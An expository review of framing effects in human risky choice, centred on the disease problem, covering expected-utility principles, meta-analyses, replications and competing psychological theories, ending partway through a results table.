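# Framing effects and preference instability in human judgments about life-and-death risks

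## The disease problem and the principle it violates

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in a different way. Psychologists and economists study these effects mostly with short written questions about money, medical treatment or public safety. The best known is about an epidemic.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the disease problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in brief classroom questionnaires. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose one of two programs to combat it. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B. A second group of 155 read the same story and chose between programs C and D.

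| Program | Description | Survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability of saving 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 600 or 0 | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that 600 die | 600 or 0 | 78% |

Older papers call this the "Asian disease" problem and newer ones often the "unusual disease" problem; the plain "disease problem" covers both.

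The two pairs of programs are the same. If 400 of the 600 people die, 200 survive, so C is the same program as A. D is the same as B because both give a 1/3 chance that everyone survives and a 2/3 chance that no one does. The sure options, A and C, leave 200 survivors, and the risky options, B and D, leave an average of (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200. The pairs differ only in their frame, the wording used to describe the outcomes. A and B are described in terms of lives saved (the gain frame), and C and D in terms of deaths (the loss frame).

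The share choosing the sure option fell from 72% in the gain frame to 22% in the loss frame. This difference of 50 percentage points is the risky-choice framing effect. Its exact size varies between studies, so it should not carry much weight. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980), an earlier technical report by Tversky and Kahneman, gives 76% and 13% for almost the same text. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries during the COVID-19 outbreak, gives 66% and 37%.

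The arithmetic also assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 are saved and the other 400 die, although Program A's description doesn't mention those 400. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions mention the people saved, the people not saved, or both.

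### What expected utility theory allows

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number representing how much the person values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

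In the disease problem, we can fix the utility scale by assigning 0 to no survivors and 1 to 600 survivors. The risky option is then worth (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0) = 1/3. The sure option is worth u(200), the utility of 200 survivors. The theory does not specify this number, which depends on the person's preferences. Someone whose greatest fear is that everyone dies might set u(200) at 1/2 and should take the sure option, while someone who values saving all 600 more than three times as much as saving 200 has a u(200) below 1/3 and should gamble.

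The first person is risk averse and the second risk seeking. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky define risk aversion as preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with an equal or higher expectation. A gamble's expectation is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Most people prefer $800 for certain to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. Risk seeking is rejecting a sure outcome for a gamble with an equal or lower expectation. Most people prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. Neither attitude is a mistake in itself, and Kahneman and Tversky grant that people are presumably entitled to their own values.

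If a person prefers A to B and also D to C, no single utility for 200 survivors can account for both choices, because the first requires u(200) to be above 1/3 and the second requires it to be below 1/3. Tversky and Kahneman explain this pattern with prospect theory, in which people don't use a single scale for outcomes but value them as gains or losses from a reference point that the wording can change.

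A person who counts every life equally could choose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other without contradiction. For such a person, u(200) is exactly 1/3, so they are indifferent between the programs and can let the wording break the tie. This case is not far-fetched, since all four programs have the same expected number of survivors. But Kahneman and Tversky report, informally and without figures, that people who saw their own conflicting answers were puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. This fits badly with indifference, because indifferent people would have no reason to be puzzled.

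### Description invariance and procedure invariance

The principle at stake is description invariance, which requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked it above the other main assumptions behind expected utility theory. The most disputed of these is cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same. Transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z) comes next, followed by dominance (an option that is at least as good in every circumstance and better in one should be preferred). They considered invariance so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Some philosophers now dispute that rationality requires it.

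Another epidemic question in the 1981 paper distinguishes a violation of cancellation from a violation of invariance. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. Yet most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by ten, so expected utility theory requires the same ranking. One can still defend these answers by giving up cancellation, as many theorists have, and saying that certainty has a special weight. In a further version, respondents learned that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and that the probability of this was 10%. If it did, one program meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were therefore again 10% and 8%, but people answered as they had when the loss of 75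 lives was certain. Giving up cancellation does not help here, because the probabilities and outcomes are identical and only the description has changed.

Violating invariance can also leave a person worse off. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and is therefore $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better combination. In the disease problem, however, neither the sure option nor the risky one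 is better in every circumstance, so comparing the two frames does not settle which answer to keep.

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic pairs description invariance with procedure invariance, the principle that different ways of eliciting a preference should give the same ranking. His main example comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers answered two types of question about the bets, whose wording stayed the same. When asked to choose one, they split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those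 who had just chosen the safer bet.

Economists tried hard to eliminate this result, using real stakes and better instructions among other things, but mostly failed. It still appears in recent work. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) includes a reanalysis of earlier data in which the safer lottery did better under choice than under valuation in 80% of comparisons.

### Kinds of framing

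*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three types of framing that are easily confused. In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, the wording shifts people between a sure option and a gamble. In attribute framing, the wording changes how one feature of a single thing is labeled. For example, a treatment with an 80% survival rate after five years has a 20% mortality rate over the same period, but patients in experiments accept it more readily when it is described by its survival rate. This effect need not involve attitudes to risk, since a favorable label may simply make the treatment look better. In goal framing, a message tries to persuade people by stressing either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it.

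Some studies do not fit neatly into one type of framing. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years; for radiation the figures are 100 and 22. When respondents saw survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they saw the matching mortality figures. The labels changed, as in attribute framing, but respondents were choosing between two risky treatments, neither of which offered a sure outcome like program A's. Results of this kind are therefore weak evidence about the disease problem, and results from the disease problem are weak evidence about choices like this one.

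### What a gap between two groups can show

The 1981 experiment used a between-subjects design, in which each student saw only one frame and the comparison was between groups. In a within-subjects design, each person answers both versions. Many researchers avoid this design because they expect participants to spot the purpose and make their answers match. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago note in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers who do use it often put filler questions or a delay between the two versions for the same reason. The between-subjects design also has a weakness, because people who see only one version supply their own context for it. Michael Birnbaum found that one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221, presumably because people compared 9 with single digits and 221 with three-digit numbers.

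Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students both frames of the disease problem in random order. Among first answers, which amount to a between-subjects experiment, 76% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 27% in the loss frame. Across all answers, the figures were 62% and 34%. Subtracting the first answers from the total gives about 48% and 40% for the second answers. The gap was therefore much larger in the first answers, and answering one version evidently influenced the answer to the other. Students deliberately matching their answers would explain only part of this at best, since only 32% of a separate group of 72 students guessed the hypothesis when asked, even under lenient marking. A longer delay between versions may reduce the influence. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, had 102 people answer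 both frames a week apart and found that the group effect was representative of individuals, although some showed no effect.

Without each student's answers in both frames, we cannot tell how many were inconsistent from the fact that 72% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 22% chose it in the loss frame. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that the gap of 50 percentage points equals the share who would switch only if the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. In that case, 22% would always choose the sure option, 28% would always gamble, and 50% would switch. But if the 22% who took the sure option in the loss frame would have gambled in the gain frame, then 72% would switch in the expected direction, 22% would switch in the opposite direction, and only 6% would be consistent. The published percentages fit any share of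 switchers from 50% to 94%. If each student had answered both versions independently and at random, with the odds observed in each frame, 62% would have given inconsistent answers.

People's answers probably vary somewhat at random, so a person who answers differently in two frames might also have done so if asked the same frame twice. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose twice between the lotteries in each of 91 pairs. The majority choice changed in only 4 pairs, but the average participant reversed slightly more than 29% of their answers, even though the wording stayed the same. Those gambles were for money, and the rate may differ for questions about lives.

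This matters to anyone who takes such answers as evidence of what people value. A health department that surveyed the public would find 72% in favor of the certain program with the gain frame and 78% in favor of the gamble with the loss frame, and either result would look like a mandate. Using both wordings equally and averaging gives 47% for the certain program, but Goldin and Reck point out that mixing frames pulls the result toward one half. They instead isolate the consistent respondents, who would choose the same program under either frame. If the frame pushes in one direction only, these respondents make up half the public, and 22 of every 50 of them, or 44%, favor the certain program. That figure gives no direct information about the other half. Kahneman and Tversky recommend putting a question in more than one frame to check how robust a preference is. This exposes the conflict but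 doesn't resolve it, and they wrote in 1981 that for the disease problem "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

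## How large and how repeatable the effect is

Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 percentage points in 1981, which is larger than most later ones. Researchers have since reported risky-choice framing effects in hundreds of papers. When they use the disease problem or something close to it, the gap is usually between 20 and 30 points and almost always in the same direction. But framing made hardly any difference in one careful experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the reason is still unclear.

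### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. This requires a common scale, because some studies record choices and others record ratings of how much people like each option. The usual scale is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.

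One method of converting choices between two programs to this scale uses odds. In the original experiment, the odds of choosing the sure option were 72 to 28, or 2.57, in the gain frame and 22 to 78, or 0.28, in the loss frame. The first is about 9.1 times the second. The natural logarithm of 9.1 is 2.2, and multiplying this by 0.55 (√3/π) gives a d of about 1.2.

*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Anton Kühberger, 2023) converts d back into percentages using the formula r = d/√(d² + 4), where r is a correlation. If the sure and risky options are equally popular overall, r is also the difference between the frames in the share of people choosing an option. A d of 0.60, for example, then corresponds to 36% choosing an option in one frame and 64% in the other. The same d means a smaller difference when one option is much more popular, so the converted figures below are approximate.

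| Evidence | d | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (1981) | about 1.2 | 50 |
| Kühberger's first meta-analysis (1998) | 0.31 | about 15 (converted) |
| Meta-analysis of disease-type problems (1999) | about 0.5 | 22 |
| Meta-analysis of papers from 1997 to 2003 (2005) | 0.44 | about 21 (converted) |
| Reanalysis of the 1998 data (2018) | 0.52 | about 25 (converted) |

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered 136 studies and 230 effect sizes, with about 30,000 participants. Its average effect is small partly because it combined very different tasks, including gambles and business decisions. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger and colleagues, 1999) covered only problems built like the disease problem. Across more than 40 studies, people chose the sure option 63% of the time in the gain frame and 41% of the time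 in the loss frame.

Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, reviewed the literature from where Kühberger had stopped and separated risky-choice framing from the other types. The disease problem alone gave a d of 0.43, almost the same as risky-choice framing as a whole. Results varied between studies by more than chance would produce, so the average does not describe a single effect common to every experiment.

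All these averages could be too high if journals mostly publish studies that find an effect. Piñon and Gambara calculated that it would take 12,377 unpublished studies to overturn their result for risky-choice framing. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero, but the published average could still be too high.

The 2018 reanalysis, by Alexander Steiger and Kühberger, dealt with inflation more directly. They used p-curve, a method that includes only statistically significant results, those with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the frame had no effect. When an effect is real and large, most significant p-values lie far below 0.05, and when there is no effect they spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Steiger and Kühberger could therefore estimate the effect from the shape of the distribution, regardless of how many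 studies without significant results went unpublished.

Correcting for publication bias with p-curve raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.52, although such corrections normally lower estimates. Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias, but this may be too favorable a reading. P-curve discards studies without statistically significant results, and if some tasks produce larger effects than others, the remaining studies will tend to be those with larger effects. Steiger and Kühberger's own estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the features of the task.

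### Many Labs

A large replication with a plan fixed in advance avoids the problem, because every result counts, significant or not. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (*Investigating variation in replicability*, 2014) retested 13 psychological effects in 36 separate samples, 25 of them in the United States. The 6,344 participants answered in a laboratory or online, in the main language of their country. The researchers kept the disease problem close to the original, but dropped the word "Asian" and replaced the United States with the participants' own country.

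The framing effect had a d of 0.60, or a gap of about 28 points. It varied little from place to place, and was not among the few of the 13 effects that clearly differed between samples by more than measurement error. Its size did not depend on whether participants reached the disease problem early or late in the session.

The Many Labs effect was roughly half as large as the original, with a d of 0.60 compared with about 1.2. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the 99% confidence interval ran from 53% to 67% of the original effect. These figures are probably the limits of d itself, since a sample of this size gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.67 around 0.60.

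Students and volunteers made up much of the Many Labs sample, but the effect is similar in size in a more representative group. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, analyzed the answers of 1,697 US adults who matched the census fairly well on sex, race, region and income but were better educated than average. Most read altered descriptions. The 118 who read the standard wording, in scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, chose the risky option 23.8% of the time in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. This gap of 23.7 points corresponds to a d of about 0.59 by the odds formula.

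DeKay's participants did not reverse their preference as a group, however. Even in the loss frame, they chose the sure option slightly more than half the time. Ellen Peters, who studies how people use numbers in decisions, says that earlier researchers did not always reproduce the literal reversal either, but that the shift toward risk in the loss frame is among the most solid findings in the field. The shift alone violates description invariance. A majority for the sure option in one frame and for the gamble in the other is more striking, but it depends on how popular the gamble was to begin with.

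A version of the problem that mentions both lives saved and deaths might provide a neutral baseline. The political scientist James Druckman tested one in a 2001 replication that also reproduced the usual effect. One group read that under the sure option "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die." Kühberger sees the result as preliminary evidence that people split about evenly when they read both halves. But DeKay's participants chose fully described sure options between 65% and 75% of the time, so an even split is not a safe baseline.

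### The pandemic replications

In 2020 the disease problem resembled events in the news. Gaines expected that people who had heard about disease policy for months would take the choice more seriously and perhaps answer more carefully. That September and October, he gave a new version to 1,000 respondents in the Cooperative Election Study, a large US online survey, and weighted their answers to represent the country.

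Respondents imagined they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy. In the scenario, scientific experts had reported that ending all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week, and two options would relax the rules more slowly. In the gain frame, Option 1 "would save 200 of those 600 people", while Option 2 had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving none. The loss frame described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Like Druckman, Gaines added a third version with both descriptions.

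The sure option was only about 5 points more popular in the gain frame than in the loss frame, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor of 0.33, which means the data were about three times as likely if the frame made no difference as if it did. Respondents who read both descriptions chose the sure option most often, which Gaines had not expected.

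Sampling error can't explain much of the difference between this result and the Many Labs figure. A 5-point gap with a p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 13 points, which is far below that figure.

Gaines then compared his result with 11 other estimates from six articles, all from experiments in 2020. None matched the original gap of 50 points, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) had by far the largest sample, with 88,181 people in 47 countries who answered the COVIDiSTRESS survey between March and May 2020. It found a d of 0.69, or a gap of about 30 points.

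Rachev and colleagues conclude that the effect was larger during the pandemic than in normal times, but part of the difference from Many Labs may come from how d was calculated. They calculated it from odds, whereas the Many Labs figure of 0.60 fits the correlation formula. With the odds formula, a gap of 28 points around an even split gives about 0.63. They also recruited through social media, and nearly three quarters of their participants were women. Their data do show that the pandemic did not make the effect disappear.

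Gaines began with the idea that a serious and familiar choice is harder to influence, which could explain why he found such a small framing effect. If so, the effect should have been weakest among the people most closely affected by the pandemic, but in his data it was stronger among them. Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, 66% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 46% in the loss frame. Among the 353 who did not, the figures were 54% and 48%. People who lost sleep over the pandemic showed a gap of about 14 points, compared with −3 for the others. These groups were too small for firm conclusions, but Rachev and colleagues also found slightly larger effects among people who were more stressed or more concerned about the virus, though the association was tiny. In *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking*, which used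 gambles for money, worry did not predict susceptibility to framing.

Naming a real disease does not explain the result either. Gaines found little sign that the other estimates depended on whether the text named COVID-19, and Otterbring and colleagues (2021) replicated Tversky and Kahneman's result with both a real disease and a hypothetical one. The survey's date is a slightly better explanation, since Gaines ran it late in the year and the effects may have shrunk over time. But the one study with two widely separated waves found about the same effect in both.

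The remaining possible explanation is the wording. "200 of those 600 people" reminds readers of the other 400, whom the original did not mention. It is also close to a proportion, and Mueller-Trede and colleagues (2018) found that gain and loss frames matter less when outcomes appear as proportions. Gaines replies that he made this change only in the versions that mention lives saved, while the results differed most from the original in the loss frame. His subgroup figures support this, with nearly half choosing the sure option in the loss frame, compared with 22% in 1981. The phrase can therefore explain only part of the difference.

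Both of Gaines's frames also described 600 deaths per week, whereas the original disease kills once. If the gamble repeats every week, its results average out at about 200 lives saved per week, the same as the sure option. Respondents who understood it that way would have had little reason to prefer either option, so we would expect a split near one half in both frames. We cannot test this with Gaines's data, but we could with an experiment that changed only the words "per week".

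### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Most experiments use 600 lives and probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so it was long unclear how much the effect depends on these numbers. Testing each such feature in its own experiment would take decades. In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022), DeKay and colleagues introduced a faster method, the metastudy, which consists of many tiny experiments, or microstudies. Each microstudy uses a different combination of features, chosen from a much larger set of possible combinations. A single microstudy has too few participants to establish anything, but analyzing all of them together shows how the effect changes with each feature while the others also vary.

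The first of their metastudies varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amount, the probability and how the probability was written, among other things. With 13 probabilities, these four features alone allow more than 600 combinations. The average gap was about 26 points, and it persisted across almost everything the researchers varied. The number of human lives at risk ranged from 60 to 6,000, so the effect is not specific to 600 lives.

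Probabilities matter more. DeKay and colleagues found that the effect was smaller when the chance of the better outcome was extreme, such as 1% or 99%, than when it was moderate, and a later experiment confirmed this. One version of prospect theory predicts that the effect should reverse at low probabilities, with people taking risks for gains and avoiding them for losses. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it.

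Surprisingly, the framing effect does not depend on having a sure option. When DeKay and colleagues replaced the sure option with a slightly risky one, the effect became up to twice as large. Real policies rarely have a certain outcome, so framing may still matter outside the laboratory. A later paper, *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options*, reports experiments with six kinds of option: a certain one, an all-or-nothing gamble and four with risk in between. The researchers tested all 15 possible pairings with 2,586 people, using scenarios about cancer, drought, investment and wildfire. Framing effects were significant in almost all of the pairings.

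It has been harder to establish which people are more susceptible to framing. Kühberger's review found that numeracy had little effect, although people who are good with numbers might be expected to notice that the two frames are equivalent. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* found that the frame significantly predicted choices, but neither numeracy nor several measures of thinking style did. This is only indirect evidence about susceptibility, because numeracy could make people less sensitive to wording without changing how often they choose the gamble overall.

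The evidence on sex is contradictory. Piñon and Gambara found larger effects in samples with more women, but in the Many Labs data the effect was larger among men (0.77) than among women (0.66). Familiarity with the problem has a clearer influence. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, the 6,946 people who recognized the problem showed a smaller effect than those who did not, so the effect may shrink as the experiment becomes better known.

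The size of the effect may also depend on culture. It differed little across the Many Labs samples, which came from about ten countries, but Rachev and colleagues found clear variation across their 47 countries that national income did not explain. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects*, compared up to 54 countries and regions on three measures of how strongly a culture puts the group before the individual. On all three, the framing effect was largest in places near the middle of the scale. This pattern needs testing on new data, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the same COVIDiSTRESS survey as Rachev and colleagues. Kühberger cites a third analysis of that survey as support for a typical effect of about 0.60, so the three papers are not independent evidence. The survey's recruitment through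 social media may also have reached different kinds of people in different countries.

### Separate groups and hypothetical choices

Almost all of this evidence comes from between-subjects experiments. Like the original result, these show that the wording changed some people's choices, but they don't show how many people it affected. For example, the percentages in the 1999 meta-analysis are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 96% of people choosing differently under the two wordings.

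The smaller gaps in later studies therefore don't prove that people are more consistent than the students of 1981 were. Gaines's 5-point gap could also arise if many people switched in opposite directions. DeKay warns against assuming that a result for groups holds for individuals, and Piñon and Gambara call for more within-subjects experiments for this reason.

The choices were also hypothetical. Gaines made the problem more realistic, but his respondents still had no power over their state's policy. Rachev and colleagues found no link between the framing effect and how closely people said they followed health guidelines. That result is weak evidence about real decisions, because wearing a mask or staying at home is very different from choosing between two programs with known probabilities.

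Gaines suggests studying how the public reacted to the words officials used, although that would be difficult. During the pandemic, officials and commentators switched haphazardly between lives saved and lives lost. People who followed that debate heard both descriptions, as Gaines's third group did, whereas each student in 1981 read only one.

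## Explanations of the effect and the wording experiments that test them

The two frames of the disease problem differ in whether they describe lives saved or deaths, and also in which people the sure option mentions. In the gain frame, it mentions only the 200 of the 600 people who will be saved, and in the loss frame, only the 400 who will die, so readers have to infer what happens to the others. Prospect theory, the best-known explanation of the framing effect, attributes it to the change from lives saved to deaths. Most rival theories attribute it at least partly to what the sure option leaves out. Psychologists have tried to separate the two causes by rewriting the options, and both seem to contribute.

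### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. The theory explains the disease problem by the reference point from which people count gains and losses. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, so the sure option is a gain of 200 lives. "400 people will die" suggests one at which nobody dies, so the same option is a loss of 400 lives.

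A value function assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated this function from choices between gambles for money. Kühberger reports that, in their median estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life counts slightly less than the one before. Saving 600 people is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, and 600 deaths are only about 1.4 times as bad as 400. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

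A weighting function does something similar to probabilities. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. A 1/3 chance of a gain has a weight of 0.336, almost the same as its probability, but a 2/3 chance of a loss has a weight of only 0.564.

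To score an option, we multiply the value of each outcome by its weight and add the results. Outcomes at the reference point, such as saving nobody in the gain frame, have a value of zero. In the gain frame, the sure option scores 200^0.88, or about 106, and the risky option scores 0.336 × 600^0.88, or about 94. The table gives the scores for both frames, along with what the risky option would score if people weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities.

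| Frame | Sure option | Risky option | Risky option with unweighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 106 | 94 | 93 |
| Loss | −439 | −353 | −418 |

The sure option scores higher in the gain frame and the risky option scores higher in the loss frame, which matches the majority choices of 1981. The value function alone produces this pattern, but only by a narrow margin in the loss frame. Most of the gamble's lead in that frame comes from the low weight given to a 2/3 chance of disaster. Loss aversion does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies the values of both options in the loss frame by the same number. A meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates put the average multiplier at 1.955, but any other positive number would give the same ranking.

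People may not value lives along the same curve as dollars. The scores also don't translate into percentages. Taken literally, they imply that everyone should choose the sure option in the gain frame and nobody should in the loss frame, but in 1981, 72% and 22% did. Predicting percentages requires a choice model, a formula that links what a person values to the probability of each answer. Kühberger points out that neither prospect theory nor expected utility theory came with one. He cites a 2023 study by Hilde Huizenga and colleagues, who wrote four theories of framing as formulas and tested them against each other. Most people's choices fitted a hybrid of several theories.

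Experiments with animals, which cannot be reacting to words, give some support to the idea of a reference point. In a 2002 experiment that Kühberger describes, Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven when they pecked a key. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. All these outcomes are gains for a bird expecting one pellet and losses for a bird expecting seven. The starlings showed a framing effect comparable to the one in humans. Expectations can evidently change attitudes to risk without language, but this does not show that the words "saved" and "die" work the same way on readers of the disease problem.

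When Kühberger and Gradl had people evaluate each option separately in 2013, the frame changed their opinion of the sure option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. This fits prospect theory less well, because by the scores above both options should look far worse in the loss frame, with the sure option falling from 106 to −439 and the gamble from 94 to −353. One difference between the options is that the description of the gamble accounts for all 600 people in both frames, while the description of the sure option accounts for only some of them.

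### Gist, valence and memory

In 1991, Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed an explanation that does not use value curves or probability weights. According to their fuzzy-trace theory, people remember both the exact information and its gist, or basic meaning, and prefer to decide by gist. The simplest gist of a number is a category such as "some" or "none". People make finer comparisons, such as "more" versus "less", only when these categories do not settle the choice.

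In the gain frame, the gist of the sure option is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that either some people will be saved or no one will be. Both options include "some saved", so people compare "some saved" with "none saved" and choose the sure option. In the loss frame, the sure option means that some people die, and the gamble means that either some die or no one dies. "None die" is better than "some die", so people choose the gamble.

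In this theory, "some" has to include "all", because the gamble's good outcome in the gain frame saves all 600 people. The gist of the sure option therefore allows for everyone being saved in the gain frame and everyone dying in the loss frame. If people decide by such a gist, the two frames are not equivalent to them.

The explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, attributes the framing effect to the valence of each option's description, meaning how good or bad it sounds. The sure option has a positive valence in the gain frame, where it mentions only people who are saved, and a negative valence in the loss frame, where it mentions only people who die. The gamble has a mixed valence in both frames because its description includes a good and a bad outcome. If people prefer positive to mixed and mixed to negative, they will choose the sure option in the gain frame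 and the gamble in the loss frame. Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory lead to the same prediction, so the original experiment cannot distinguish among the three accounts.

Valence could matter because of emotion, since an option that mentions only survivors is more pleasant to read about than one that mentions only deaths. Early brain research seemed to support this. In 2006, De Martino and colleagues reported more activity in the amygdala, a region often linked to fear, when people chose in line with the frame, and more activity in a region linked to effortful control when they chose against it. But a 2017 study found no direct role for the amygdala. Another study that year linked choices in line with the frame to the brain's resting activity, which does not suggest a contest between emotion and control. Kühberger concludes that this research cannot yet be used to distinguish between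 the theories.

Query theory explains framing effects by the order in which people think of reasons. According to the theory, people look for reasons for one option and then for the other, and the first option has an advantage because the reasons already in mind make opposing ones harder to recall. The frame influences which option they consider first. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved might begin with reasons for saving those people for certain, while someone who reads that 400 people will die might begin with reasons for trying to prevent those deaths.

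Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers. The frame influenced the order of people's reasons (d = 0.34), and the order and content of those reasons accounted for part of the frame's effect on choices. Experiments in which researchers set the order themselves provide better evidence that the order causes part of the effect. Reversing the usual order cut the framing effect from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39, and the confidence intervals (0.74 to 1.09 and 0.25 to 0.53) do not overlap.

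It is uncertain how much of this applies to the disease problem. The 27 papers also cover choices between earlier and later rewards and between options with several features, and a d of 0.92 is well above the typical value of about 0.6 for the disease problem. More than two fifths of the effect also remained after the reversal. Query theory is compatible with the other theories because it describes how people reach a choice but does not explain why a particular frame brings one set of reasons to mind first. Composto and colleagues see it as a possible account of the mental process behind the behavior that prospect theory describes mathematically.

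### Completing and cutting the descriptions

If the effect depends on what the sure option leaves out, it should disappear when the option is complete. Kühberger tested this in 1995 by adding the missing outcome, so that the sure option in the gain frame became "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". He reports in his review that the framing effect disappears with this change, and several later studies had the same result.

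In the same 1995 paper, Kühberger also described the sure option only by what would not happen. In the gain frame 400 people would not be saved, and in the loss frame 200 people would not die. The framing effect then reversed, with the sure option more popular in the loss frame. Prospect theory has trouble explaining this if the word "saved" is supposed to set the reference point, since the gain frame still used that word. A defender could reply that "400 people will not be saved" sounds like a loss and moves the reference point back. But as DeKay notes, the theory has no rule for such negations, so it can explain the result only after the fact.

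Other experiments removed parts of the risky option. In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner gave 558 people in the United States and Europe four problems about contaminated water, genetically engineered crops, a fish disease and an endangered forest. Some participants read the full risky option. Others read only the chance that everything would be saved (in the gain frame) or lost (in the loss frame). A third group read only the chance that nothing would be saved (in the gain frame) or lost (in the loss frame).

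Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make different predictions about what happens when the description of the gamble omits the possibility that nothing is saved. In prospect theory, saving nothing has a value of zero, so omitting it does not change the gamble's value and the framing effect should remain. In fuzzy-trace theory, the effect comes entirely from the contrast between "some" and "none". Without "none", both options mean "some saved" in the gain frame or "some lost" in the loss frame, so the effect should disappear.

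Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China (*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, 2021). The table shows how often people chose the risky option in the gain and loss frames.

| What the risky option mentions | Kühberger and Tanner: gain, loss | Zhou and colleagues: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30%, 61% | 44%, 65% |
| Only the chance that all are saved or all are lost | 52%, 48% | 57%, 54% |
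| Only the chance that none are saved or none are lost | 23%, 78% | 31%, 76% |

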